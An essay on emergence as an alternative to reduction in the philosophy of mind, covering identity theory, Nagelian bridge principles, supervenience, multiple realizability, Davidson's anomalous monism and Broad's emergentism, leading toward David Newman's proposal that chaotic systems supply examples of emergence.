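# Emergence as an Alternative to Reduction in the Philosophy of Mind, and Whether Chaotic Systems Supply Examples

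## What it would mean to reduce psychology to physics

In the philosophy of mind, emergence is the idea that mental states depend on physical processes in the brain but keep some autonomy from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* places this idea between extreme forms of dualism, which deny the dependence, and reductionism, which denies the autonomy. Philosophers have argued about emergence since the nineteenth century and still disagree about what the autonomy consists in. In the 1990s the philosopher David Newman proposed that chaos theory supplies examples of emergence. Chaotic systems follow exact laws, but tiny differences between their starting states grow into large differences later. Newman suggested that the brain is a chaotic system and that mental states are emergent for that reason.

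A toothache depends on the nervous system, so the pain stops when a dentist's injection blocks the signals from the tooth. A psychologist would describe the patient's distress, belief that a dentist can help and wish to put off the visit. But a physicist could describe every charge and molecule in the patient's head without using words like "distress", "belief" or "wish". Reductionists hold that the psychological description nonetheless follows from the physical one, or that both descriptions refer to the same things. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "follows from" and "the same things" mean.

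### Types, tokens and the identity theory

The claim that pains are brain states is ambiguous because "pain" can refer to a type or a token. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew this distinction in 1906 using the word "the", which is a single English word but occurs about twenty times on a printed page. He called the word a type and each occurrence a token. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* applies the distinction to mental states, so that pain is a type and one person's pain on one occasion is a token of it. "Pain is common after surgery" must be about the type, since no single pain is common.

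A property is a feature that many things can share, such as weighing ten kilograms or being in pain. Two token pains belong to the same type because in each case somebody has the property of being in pain. So a philosopher can hold that every token pain is a physical event and still deny that pain is a physical type. Every clock, for example, is a physical object, but clocks have no single physical structure in common. If pain is a physical type, however, every token pain is also physical.

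Physicalism is the broader doctrine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the view that fundamental physical phenomena wholly constitute and completely determine all natural phenomena. On this view, once the physical facts are in place, the pain is too, and no extra law is needed to connect them.

The identity theory, which U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart developed in the 1950s, is the more specific claim that experiences are brain processes. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, insisted that this meant strict identity. Only distinct things can be correlated, as footprints are with a burglar, so if aches were merely correlated with brain processes, they would be something extra. Smart's model was lightning, where the flash and the electrical discharge are one thing with an everyday description and a scientific one.

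One objection is that people can talk about their aches while knowing nothing of neurophysiology. Smart replied that they can also talk about lightning while knowing nothing of electricity. The identity is a discovery about the world, and the words "ache" and "brain process" can refer to the same event even though they differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* therefore calls the position "an ontological, not a translational physicalism".

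Smart's positive argument appealed to simplicity. If sensations were something more than brain processes, nature would need special laws to connect them with configurations of perhaps billions of neurons. Feigl called such leftovers "nomological danglers", things that hang off the network of scientific law without being part of it. Smart found them unbelievable and admitted that this was "largely a confession of faith". Some emergentists believe in exactly these laws, and Smart's argument shows that their view is less simple, but not that it is contradictory.

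Many later physicalists gave up Smart's claim about types. Non-reductive physicalists agree that the physical constitutes or determines everything, but they deny that mental kinds are identical with physical kinds. They often argue that creatures with very different physical workings could have the same kind of pain, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability.

### Nagel's model of reduction

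Philosophers of science treated reduction as a relation between theories. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel described it as explaining one theory, or a set of experimental laws, by a theory that usually belongs to another domain. Explanation here means logical derivation, and Nagel's main example is temperature.

The science of heat includes the Boyle–Charles law for gases:

pV = kT

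Here p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature and k a constant for a given quantity of gas. Mechanics has terms for pressure and volume but none for temperature. Nagel assumes that the gas consists of perfectly elastic spherical molecules of equal mass, which are very small compared with the distances between them and subject only to the forces of impact. His statistical assumption is roughly that a molecule is equally likely to be in any small region of the container and in any small range of velocities, within limits set by the total energy. Pressure is the average momentum that the molecules transfer to the walls.

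The calculation is short in a cubical box of side L. A molecule of mass m that approaches a wall at speed u transfers momentum 2mu when it bounces, and it returns after a time 2L/u, so its average force on the wall is mu²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall, L², and adding up over all the molecules gives a pressure equal to the sum of mu² divided by V. Motion is equally likely in all three dimensions, so the sum of mu² is one third of the sum of mv², where v is a molecule's full speed. The total kinetic energy E is half the sum of mv². Hence:

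pV = 2E/3

(Nagel calls E the mean kinetic energy. For a fixed number of molecules the mean and the total differ only by a constant factor.)

This looks like the Boyle–Charles law, but it contains no temperature. Nagel therefore adds a postulate, 2E/3 = kT, and the law follows. Some such postulate is needed because, apart from exceptions that make no difference here, a valid argument cannot have a term in its conclusion that is missing from its premises. Nagel accordingly set two formal conditions on reduction. Connectability requires assumptions that link the distinctive terms of the reduced theory to terms of the reducing theory. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow from the reducing theory together with those assumptions. Philosophers now call the linking assumptions bridge principles.

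Nagel considered whether a bridge principle is a truth about meanings, a convention or a factual hypothesis. He ruled out the first for temperature, because the meaning of "temperature" in the science of heat includes nothing about molecular energies. He thought the choice between the other two depended on how one sets out the theory. If molecular energy can be determined experimentally only through temperature, the postulate linking the two works as a convention. If the energy can be calculated independently from viscosity or heat flow, the postulate is a factual hypothesis that can be tested. Nagel argued that redefining "temperature" as mean kinetic energy does not help, because one would then derive a sentence that resembles the Boyle–Charles law but has a different meaning.

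The logical form matters too. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* gives the textbook version, in which each concept F of the reduced theory needs a concept P of the reducing theory that applies to exactly the same things:

∀x (Fx ↔ Px)

In words, for every x, x is F if and only if x is P. This two-way link allows P to replace F in any law. Nagel pointed out that a one-way link, "if P, then F", does not in general allow this replacement, so the derivation can fail.

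Even the standard example of a successful reduction, that of temperature to mean molecular kinetic energy, does not identify temperature with one mechanical property in every system. Nagel postulates that temperature is proportional to this energy in an ideal gas. NTHU's *temperature*, lecture notes from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, works out the contrasting case of a large collection of spins, tiny magnets that can point with or against a magnetic field. There the temperature is inversely proportional to the average energy of each spin, with a minus sign, and it can be negative.

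Nagel thought a reduction of psychology would be much less dramatic than its critics feared. *The Reduction of Theories*, Anderson's slides on Nagel's chapter, quotes Nagel's reply to the objection that a headache is not an arrangement of particles in the skull. Nagel wrote that if scientists found the detailed physical and physiological conditions for headaches, they would have explained headaches without showing them to be illusory. They would have discovered the conditions under which headaches do in fact occur, not a logically necessary connection between those conditions and headaches.

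Nagel's model is too modest to rule out some cases that few people would call reductions. A certain brain state and a headache might always occur together because a basic law of nature, additional to those of physics, connects them. That law would have the two-way form of a bridge principle, and one could use it to derive truths about headaches, but it would be one of Smart's danglers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* notes that co-occurrence alone can make a two-way conditional true without amounting to a reduction. Some philosophers have therefore required bridge principles to state identities, which brings Nagel's model closer to Smart's example of lightning and electrical discharge.

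### Supervenience

Dependence is easier to secure than reduction. The usual way to state it is supervenience: there can be no difference in the higher-level properties without a difference in the lower-level ones. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the standard strong version in 1984. Let A be a family of higher-level properties, here the mental ones, and B a family of lower-level properties, here the physical ones. A strongly supervenes on B if and only if, necessarily, whenever something has a property F in A, it also has some property G in B such that, necessarily, anything with G has F. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily":

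□ ∀x ∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx ∧ □ ∀y (Gy → Fy))]

Under the formula, anyone in pain has some physical property that underlies the pain, and anyone else with that property must also be in pain. Two people who are physically exactly alike therefore cannot differ in whether they are in pain.

The inner conditional, Gy → Fy, runs in one direction only. A different G may underlie the pain of a different person, and the definition does not require a single physical property that all and only those in pain have. Joining every suitable G with "or" might give a two-way link, but the list might never end, and philosophers dispute whether the result would be a property that could figure in a physical law.

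Supervenience falls short in a second way, because to say that it holds is to claim a pattern of dependence without explaining it. The British emergentists of the early twentieth century accepted the dependence. C. D. Broad, for instance, wrote that the parts and their arrangement "completely determined" the emergent features of a whole, but denied that anyone could deduce those features from knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. *The Emergent Mind* (1993), a Princeton dissertation that set out to revive the emergentist position, requires more than Nagel did. It holds that explaining the supervenience of the mental on the physical would mean proving the mental facts from the physical facts, using only bridge principles that are knowable without experiment. A person could be certain that pain supervenes on the brain without knowing how to begin such a proof.

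The implications of supervenience also depend on what "necessarily" means. If it means absolute necessity, supervenience fits physicalism. If it means necessity given the laws of nature, and those laws include special ones that tie brains to minds, supervenience is compatible with strong emergence. This kind of emergence contradicts physicalism, usually by adding fundamentally new powers or laws. People who disagree about whether the mind is physical can therefore accept the same formula.

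### What anyone can derive and what exists

Much of the trouble in this debate comes from confusing epistemic claims with ontological ones. An epistemic claim concerns what someone could know, predict or derive. An ontological claim concerns what there is, for instance whether being in pain is a further property in addition to the physical ones. Nagel's reductions are mainly epistemic, since they relate bodies of statements and their success depends on the state of the sciences. As Anderson notes, thermodynamics is reducible to the mechanics of the nineteenth century but not to that of the eighteenth, yet heat itself did not change in between.

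Failure to derive something is poor evidence, by itself, that it is something new. Broad's test for emergence was that the properties of a whole cannot be deduced "even in theory", and he meant it to mark a real division in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the identity theory objects that this test is too epistemological, because chaos theory shows that even a deterministic theory can have physical consequences we cannot predict. This objection is a problem for anyone who hopes to find emergence in chaos, because if chaos only limits prediction, it gives no reason to believe in properties beyond the physical ones.

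Successful prediction does not settle the ontological question either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* quotes Smart's view that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, a form of dualism on which mental states are by-products of the brain and have no effects. Smart preferred materialism because it was simpler, so a dualist who cares less about simplicity could accept all his data and still reject materialism.

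Newman has to answer both questions. He gave an early version of his proposal as a talk in December 1993, developed it in his 1995 dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, *Chaos and Consciousness*, and drew on two of the dissertation's chapters for "Emergence and Strange Attractors" (Newman 1996). He published a further paper, on chaos and the mind–body problem, in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 2001. His case needs four claims. The first is a precise definition of emergence. The second is that some property of chaotic systems meets that definition. Newman proposes the property of being in the basin of attraction of a strange attractor, which means, roughly, being in a state from which the system will settle into an intricate, never-repeating pattern of motion. "Emergence and Strange Attractors" argues for these two claims and concludes that non-reductive relations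 between theories are necessary and that a non-reductive account of the mind is possible. To show that such an account is true, Newman also has to show that the brain is chaotic in the relevant way and that mental states are properties of the kind he defined. The last claim doesn't follow from the one before it, because a brain could be chaotic without its chaos having anything to do with pain.

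## Why many philosophers rejected reduction for the mind

By the 1990s most philosophers of mind thought that nobody could reduce psychology to physics in the way Ernest Nagel described. Newman's proposal would have little point if they were wrong. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, repeats Jerry Fodor's remark that non-reductive physicalism had been the conventional wisdom since the 1970s. Its supporters appealed to the variety of creatures that can have minds, or to the way people work out what others believe. Arguments from conscious experience led some philosophers to doubt physicalism of any kind.

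### One mental kind, many physical kinds

Hilary Putnam published the most influential argument in 1967, in a paper that he later retitled *The nature of mental states* (1975). Like Smart, he thought that the meaning of "pain" did not rule out the identity theory, but he objected to the theory on empirical grounds. Anyone who says that pain is a brain state has to find a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no physically possible creature without pain could be in. The same state must be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and in any extraterrestrials that can feel pain.

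Putnam admitted that evolution might have given a psychological state the same physical correlate in different species. The eyes of octopuses and mammals, for example, have almost the same structure, although they evolved from different kinds of cells. But the identity theory requires a shared physical correlate for every psychological state. If even one state, such as hunger, had different correlates in mammals and octopuses, the theory would be false, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one did.

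In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument to every science other than physics. His example was Gresham's law in economics. When two kinds of money have the same face value, people hoard the kind that is intrinsically worth more and spend the other. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description of all of them would be a long list joined by "or". Fodor wrote that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if such a list matched a single physical kind.

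By a kind Fodor meant, roughly, a class of things that figures in a science's laws. (Things that someone has carried to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower form a class, but no science has laws about it.) A physical state realizes a mental one if being in the physical state is what being in the mental state amounts to for that creature. The argument for psychology then runs:

1. Reducing psychology to physics requires bridge principles that are laws and that link each psychological kind to one physical kind.
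2. The states that realize a psychological kind in different creatures need have nothing in common physically.
3. The only physical predicate that covers them all is therefore a disjunction, "P₁ or P₂ or P₃ …", and a mixed disjunction of this sort is not a physical kind.
4. So psychology does not reduce to physics.

None of this counts against token physicalism, since each pain can still be a physical event. Fodor thought his view also explained why psychological laws have exceptions when the basic laws of physics have none. Some of the physical states that realize a psychological law's cause may not lead, by physical law, to any state that realizes its effect.

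A reductionist can reply that the disjunction itself serves as the bridge. Pain would then be the property of being in one of the states that realize it in humans, reptiles, Martians and so on. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc, and Fodor gave a reason. He thought it a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but not a law that sunlight or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat. So joining two kinds with "or" does not always make a third kind. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, found this incomplete. Even if the disjunction is not a kind, the laws of nature guarantee that it applies to exactly the creatures in pain, and Fodor had not explained why a reduction needs more than that.

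Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, identified a problem with mixed disjunctions and used it against Fodor. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of green samples have convinced everyone that jade is green, and records then show that every sample was jadeite. Nobody would have any evidence about nephrite, so the samples would not confirm "Jade is green" in the way that instances normally confirm a law. Philosophers say that jade is not projectible, meaning that finding a feature in some jade is not in itself a reason to expect it in the next piece. Block gives a medical parallel. If ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, it has helped 50,000 people who have arthritis or lupus, but that is no evidence that it helps with lupus.

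Kim asked why pain should be any better off than jade. Suppose psychologists have confirmed, in humans, that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If this is true because of how human brains are wired, there is no reason to expect it of Martians whose brains are wired differently. And if pain and the disjunction of its realizers go together as a matter of law, then either both are fit to appear in scientific laws or neither is. If both are, the disjunction can serve in a bridge principle. If neither is, there is no general science of pain to be irreducible. There are only sciences of human pain, reptilian pain and so on, and each of these could reduce to the physical science of the creatures concerned. Kim took the second option. His bridge principles apply to one species, or one type of physical structure, at a time:

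S → (M ↔ P)

In words, anything with structure S has the mental property M if and only if it has the physical property P. Brains differ within a species and change over a lifetime, but Kim replied that one can define the structures as narrowly as necessary. In the extreme case, each person's psychology would reduce to that person's neurobiology. That would still be a reduction, though it might be useless for research.

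Fodor (1997) answered Kim in *Special sciences*, a sequel to his earlier paper. As Loewer explains the reply, confirmation depends on which predicates scientists use as well as on what those predicates apply to, so "pain" may be projectible even though the equivalent disjunction is not. Fodor added that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". He has a point, because Kim's argument assumes that different mechanisms will produce different regularities, and that is an empirical matter. If Gresham's law is true, it holds for both coins and paper money despite their physical differences. But it is then puzzling that such different mechanisms produce the same result, and Fodor admitted that he had no idea why.

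Loewer uses Philip Kitcher's example of what physics might miss. In the early eighteenth century John Arbuthnot found that boys had outnumbered girls among London births in each of the previous 82 years. A physical history of every conception would imply the totals, but the pattern would still look like a coincidence, whereas R. A. Fisher's work on natural selection explains it. Loewer adds that someone who knew all the physics, and which physical states realize which higher-level ones, could go through the cases and discover any exceptionless regularity. The example therefore supports the value of biology as a way of understanding the world more than it supports the existence of biological laws over and above the physical ones.

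Other reductionists question whether multiple realization is as common as Putnam and Fodor assumed. In *The Material Mind* (published in French, English edition 2025), Kistler doubts that it is common for cognitive capacities that humans share with other animals. Laboratory research on vision and memory presupposes that the species under study share the relevant mechanisms. Its success suggests that humans share many visual mechanisms with macaques and cats, and some basic learning mechanisms even with *Aplysia*, a marine slug. If many species share a mechanism, a single bridge principle could cover them all. This is good evidence about vision and conditioning, but it doesn't show that pain in an octopus works like pain in a human. It also doesn't cover creatures that could exist but don't, and Fodor insisted that a bridge law must hold in every case that the laws of nature allow.

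### Davidson's case against strict psychological laws

Donald Davidson rejected reduction for a reason that would apply even if humans were the only creatures with minds. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, a paper of 1970, began from three principles:

- **Causal interaction.** At least some mental events cause physical events or are effects of them.
- **The nomological character of causality.** Where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
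- **The anomalism of the mental.** There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that a strict law states conditions under which an effect will occur, without exception. The principles seem to conflict. Whoever sank the battleship *Bismarck* did so because of perceptions, calculations and decisions. If those decisions caused bodily movements, and causes require strict laws, there should be strict laws about decisions.

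Davidson's solution was that events cause one another however they are described, whereas a law covers events only under certain descriptions. For example, the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 can also be described as the cause of the destruction of Pompeii. A geological law might cover it under a description in terms of pressure and magma, but no law covers it as "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii". Suppose that a mental event m causes a physical event. Some strict law covers the two events. The law can't be psychological, or link the psychological to the physical, because there are no strict laws of those sorts. So it must be a physical law, which means that m has a physical description and is therefore a physical event. On this position, which Davidson called anomalous monism, every mental event that interacts with the physical world is a physical event, but no strict laws connect mental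 types with physical types. His argument is unusual in using the failure of reduction as a premise for a kind of physicalism.

Davidson's argument depends mostly on the third principle, which he defended by considering what it takes to attribute a belief. If a man answers "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, his answer shows that he believes it only if he understands English, means to answer and takes the sounds as a question. Any attempt to define the belief by such behavior therefore has to keep adding conditions that are themselves mental. People make sense of one belief by fitting it together with other beliefs, desires and intentions, and they revise these attributions together to make the person reasonably rational. Physics has no counterpart to this standard of rationality. Davidson concluded that psychology and physics could not be tightly connected if each was to keep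 relying on its own kind of evidence, though he granted that his case was not a proof.

A reductionist can reply that requiring strict laws is asking too much. Davidson allowed rough generalizations linking mental and physical events, and supposed that most practical knowledge and most science were similarly rough. Kim expected psychological laws to be statistical or hedged, and noted that those of human physiology and anatomy are too. If physiology can count as physical without strict laws of its own, their absence from psychology proves little. The argument also applies poorly to sensations. Rationality helps determine what someone believes, but it is hard to see how it would prevent a law linking toothache to activity in certain nerves. Davidson's own test for the mental relied on verbs like "believe" and "intend". It counted pains as mental only through a device that would also count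 the collision of two distant stars as mental if it happened just as someone noticed a pencil starting to roll.

Philosophers who agreed with Davidson about laws objected instead that his view left mental properties with no causal role. Campbell and Bickhard, in *Physicalism, Emergence and Downward Causation*, apply an argument of Kim's to anomalous monism. If every mental event has a physical description, and physical causes are enough to bring about every physical effect, then the event already has all its effects under its physical description. A red ball may break a window, but its redness has nothing to do with the breakage. In the same way, a decision might move an arm even though its being a decision made no difference. Davidson could answer that causation relates events and not their descriptions, but that secures a causal role for the event without showing that its mental properties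 have one.

### What experience leaves unexplained

The best-known arguments about experience come from Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel, who wrote on theory reduction), Frank Jackson and Joseph Levine. In a 1974 essay, Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by echolocation, and a scientist could learn how the mechanism works without learning what it is like for the bat to use it. Thomas Nagel argued that an experience essentially involves a particular point of view, whereas physical science becomes more objective by depending less on any one point of view. A physical account of experience would therefore move away from what it has to explain. He concluded only that nobody yet understood how physicalism could be true, not that it was false.

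Jackson drew a stronger conclusion in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the physical facts about colour vision. When she leaves the room, she sees something red for the first time and learns what seeing red is like. Jackson argued that because she already knew all the physical facts, the fact she learns is not physical. He later gave up this conclusion. In 1983, Levine wrote of an "explanatory gap". If pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, physiologists could explain how an injury makes the fibres fire and how the firing makes the person pull away, but they would not have explained why the firing hurts. Levine presented this as a gap in understanding and did not claim that pain is non-physical.

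Physicalists reply that such arguments depend on treating a difference between concepts as a difference between things. Papineau compares pain with Tully, the Roman orator better known as Cicero. Nobody could deduce from the physical truths alone that Tully had brown hair, because a person can understand the name "Tully" without knowing which physically described person it refers to. Tully was still a physical man. Papineau argues that, in the same way, a person can have the concept of pain without knowing which brain activity it refers to. On this view, Mary gains a new way of thinking about a property she had already studied.

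The reply shows that physicalism could be true despite the gap, but the comparison with Tully is not perfect. Nothing about Tully's hair remains mysterious once we know which man the name refers to, but it still seems reasonable to ask why the activity of certain neurons hurts, even when we know which ones are active in pain. Putnam had already described how an identity theorist would respond. If pain is a brain state, it makes no sense to ask what makes the pain accompany the brain state, just as it makes no sense to ask what makes light accompany electromagnetic radiation if light is that radiation. This answer works only for someone who accepts the identity, so non-reductive physicalists, who deny that pain is a physical kind, need some other account of why pain and the brain state go together.

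### Functionalism and bare supervenience

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, one that counts as pain because of its role in a creature's organization. He modelled a creature as an automaton with a table of instructions. For each internal state and set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each possible next state and movement, but it does not specify what the states are made of. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C-fibre stimulation could be enough for pain in humans, and a silicon-based state could be enough in Martians. Functionalists can therefore say what pains in different species have in common without identifying a physical kind that they share. Functionalism does not imply physicalism, however, because, as Putnam remarked, a body together with a soul could also have the right organization.

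In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block objected that the right organization may not be enough for experience. He imagined giving the people of China two-way radios and linking them to an artificial body, so that for an hour they carried out the instructions in a human being's machine table. The whole system would then have the organization that functionalists identify with being in pain, but it is hard to believe that the system would feel pain in addition to whatever the individual people feel. Functionalists can reply that a mass of neurons seems just as unlikely to feel pain when we consider the cells one by one. Putnam had excluded creatures whose parts themselves have the relevant organization, to rule out swarms of bees. That would also rule out the population of China, but if organization is all that matters, it is unclear why the nature of the parts should make a difference.

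Kim also challenged functionalists on reduction. If being in pain is having some state that plays a certain role, and only three states can play it, then being in pain is just being in one of those three states, which is again a mixed disjunction. Block had asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them pains. Kim answered that, for a functionalist, they share only the role. He acknowledged that a more natural answer is that they all hurt. But people who give that answer would regard the hurting as a further fact even if science found one brain state behind every pain, and Kim noted that many emergentists apparently held this view.

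Supervenience requires no theory of what pain is, and Davidson held that it was compatible with his denial of strict laws linking mental and physical events. Other philosophers applied the idea to whole worlds, so that any two worlds exactly alike physically must be alike in every way. Campbell and Bickhard report two of Kim's objections to this global version. It allows a world that differs from ours by one hydrogen atom, in some remote region, to contain no minds. Worse, it does not explain how anything mental depends on anything physical. Kim called the claim "a mere article of faith" unless someone can point to specific correlations between the two. Kim's own strong supervenience avoids the problem of the distant atom, but it too leaves the dependence unexplained.

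Terence Horgan held that physicalism requires such an explanation. Crane (2001), in *The significance of emergence*, quotes his requirement that any "unexplained explainers" must be facts or laws within physics. Horgan meant this to separate physicalists from the emergentists of the early twentieth century, who accepted basic laws linking minds to bodies. Crane argues that non-reductive physicalists cannot use the requirement to distinguish their metaphysics from emergentism, because both camps hold that mental properties are distinct from physical properties and belong to physical objects. According to Crane, the two camps differ only in what they expect science to be able to explain.

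This is persuasive if the distinctness concerns what exists. Loewer distinguishes that view from a weaker one, on which the special sciences have their own concepts and methods but describe a structure that the laws of physics fully determine. A physicalist who holds the weaker view does not need emergence. Loewer thinks that Fodor holds the stronger view, with kinds and laws over and above those of physics, so he counts Fodor as a sort of emergentist. He also finds the stronger view very implausible, because the laws of physics already determine how every particle moves and seem to leave nothing for the additional laws to determine.

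Emergence thus appealed to philosophers who accepted that the mind depends on the brain but doubted that anyone could reduce it to the brain, and who wanted more than a difference in vocabulary between the two. They could accept the early emergentists' extra laws and give up physicalism. Newman instead appeals to chaotic systems, which obey only ordinary physical laws. If some of their properties are still irreducible, extra laws can't be the reason.

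## How Broad and Newman defined emergence

John Stuart Mill described emergence in *A System of Logic* (1843), before philosophers had a name for it. He was interested in what happens when several causes act together. Sometimes the joint effect is the sum of the effects that each cause would have had alone. If two forces push a particle in different directions, for example, it ends up where it would have been if they had acted one after the other. Mill called such effects homopathic. In chemistry this rule breaks down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid, which react to form common salt and water:

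NaOH + HCl → NaCl + H₂O

A caustic base and an acid react to form salt water, whose effects are not a mixture of theirs. Mill called such effects heteropathic and thought chemistry and biology were full of them, though he could conceive of psychology reducing to physiology. In 1875 George Henry Lewes renamed the heteropathic effects "emergent" and the additive ones "resultant".

Mill's test counts too many effects as emergent. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, mention Alexander Bain's 1870 observation that a triple dose of medicine does not make a patient recover three times as fast. Effects fail to add up in much of physics too, yet physicists can often derive the combined effect from general laws. So if emergence is to be an alternative to reduction, its definition has to concern whether the combined effect follows from such laws.

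### Broad's test

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, pointed out that we learn even simple addition from experience. If we know how much water each of two taps puts into a tank in a minute when it runs alone, it does not follow logically that the two together will put in the sum. They may share a pipe, so that each runs more slowly when both are open, or one may be hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes on mixing. To predict what a whole will do, we always need a law of composition, which states how the behaviour of the parts combines. In mechanics, one simple law has worked for wholes of every sort. Broad asked whether chemistry and biology have anything similar.

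Broad considers wholes made of parts A, B and C in some arrangement R. He calls their characteristic properties emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with a different arrangement. The phrase about other wholes excludes the behaviour of clocks, because a person who has never seen a clock can predict how one will run from its construction and what springs and wheels do elsewhere.

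Broad thought that silver chloride was different, as far as anyone then knew. Its elements and their arrangement fix its properties, since every sample with that composition has them and nothing else does. But chemists had no general law for deriving a compound's properties from those of its elements, nor separate laws for silver compounds and chlorine compounds that they could combine to predict the properties of silver chloride. To find out how it behaves, they had to study samples of it. Broad suggested that the same might be true of living bodies. A physiologist might know everything about how the chemicals in a body behave in test tubes and still have to study living bodies to learn how those chemicals behave in them.

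Broad called a law trans-ordinal if it links a whole's emergent properties to its composition, because such a law connects one order of complexity with the next. Intra-ordinal laws connect properties within a single order. A living body has mass, as stones do, and this requires no special law. Only living things have a heartbeat, but much of it might follow from mechanics and chemistry together with the body's structure. The power to reproduce might not follow from these, in which case a trans-ordinal law would simply state that matter arranged in this way can reproduce. Broad saw nothing unscientific in such laws, which support predictions and experiments like any others. They are unusual only in that nobody can discover them before coming across an instance. Mill's heteropathic laws connect causes with later effects, whereas a trans-ordinal law connects a whole's structure with properties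 it has at the same time.

Broad used "in theory" to set human limitations aside. He imagined a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and see atoms. If the emergent theory of chemistry is true, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed a sample. If the theory is false, he could predict that an electric discharge would make nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia, and that the ammonia would dissolve readily in water. He could also predict what the gas would do to the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. Even then, he could not predict that it would smell of anything, let alone that it would smell as ammonia does, unless he had smelled it or been told. He is in much the same position as Jackson's Mary in her black-and-white room.

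Broad gave the name "trans-physical" to laws that connect microscopic events with smells, colours and other such qualities, and he held that these laws had to be emergent. He was more cautious about chemistry and biology, where an apparently emergent law might always turn out to reflect poor knowledge of microscopic structure, or poor mathematics. He thought that mathematical difficulty, however great, had no bearing on whether something is emergent. If chaotic systems are merely hard to calculate, then by his standard they are no more emergent than clocks.

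### What happened to the chemical examples

The best-known account of what happened next is Brian McLaughlin's "The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism" (1992), which opens Bedau's anthology *Emergence*. McLaughlin interpreted Broad and his predecessors as believing in configurational forces. Gravity and electrical attraction act between any two suitable particles. A configurational force would be just as fundamental, but only particles in certain complex arrangements could exert it. The atoms in a living cell, for instance, might move in ways that nobody could predict from the forces between pairs of particles. McLaughlin thought that this idea was coherent, and that even classical mechanics could accommodate such forces, but that they do not exist.

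McLaughlin attributed the movement's fall to quantum mechanics, and so to "advances in science, not philosophical criticism". He pointed to Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which suggested how physics might explain the chemical properties of the elements, and to a calculation that Walter Heitler and Fritz London published in 1927, two years after Broad's book. Heitler and London showed how two hydrogen atoms bond, using the electrical forces among the electrons and protons and the general laws of quantum mechanics, without a law peculiar to hydrogen molecules.

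Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this history. Philosophers attacked emergentism from the start. In 1926, Stephen Pepper argued that emergent properties must either reduce to physical ones or have no effect on them. Other critics asked why the laws of motion should be any less dependent on experience than the laws of chemistry. Many physicists, however, were sympathetic to emergentism. Bohr wrote in 1933 that biology had to take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. Hilbert and Sartenaer found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and McLaughlin had cited very little evidence that anyone saw it as one. They make a good case that he was wrong about why emergentism went out of fashion. But they explicitly leave aside whether it was false, and the 1927 calculation counts against Broad's view of chemical bonding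 whether or not anyone noticed at the time.

Some philosophers of chemistry still think that the reduction is incomplete. Scerri, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, describes a long-standing problem about molecules with the same formula but different structures. Physicists calculate how a molecule behaves from its Hamiltonian, a mathematical expression for its total energy, and two such molecules have the same Hamiltonian. So the structure does not strictly follow from quantum mechanics. Broad gave the example of acetone and propionaldehyde, which contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportions but behave very differently, and he noted that chemists attribute this to their structures. But a failure to derive the structure is not emergence by his definition, because he gave the archangel the arrangement of the parts at the outset. He denied that anyone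 could deduce the properties of the whole from the parts and their arrangement.

Quantum chemistry did not explain the smell of ammonia. The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind's *Emergence* (2013) accordingly treats conscious experience as the most plausible remaining candidate for emergence that is more than a limit on human knowledge. Not every emergentist had expected emergent properties to change how matter behaves. In 1920, Samuel Alexander allowed that a being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict how all matter would be distributed, but not the qualities of life and mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers his position very close to non-reductive physicalism. Newman's proposal resembles Alexander's in leaving the laws of physics unchanged.

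### Newman's three clauses

Newman wanted to repair two defects in earlier definitions. One was that they made emergence relative to current knowledge. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had argued in 1948 that a property can be emergent only relative to a particular theory, so that to call it emergent is to admit ignorance. For example, the properties of silver chloride were emergent relative to the chemistry that Broad knew, but better theories could make them stop being emergent without any change in the compound. This is awkward for philosophers who want emergence to be a feature of the world. Bedau and his co-editor Paul Humphreys think that Hempel and Oppenheim's argument reinforced the scepticism about emergence that prevailed for much of the later twentieth century.

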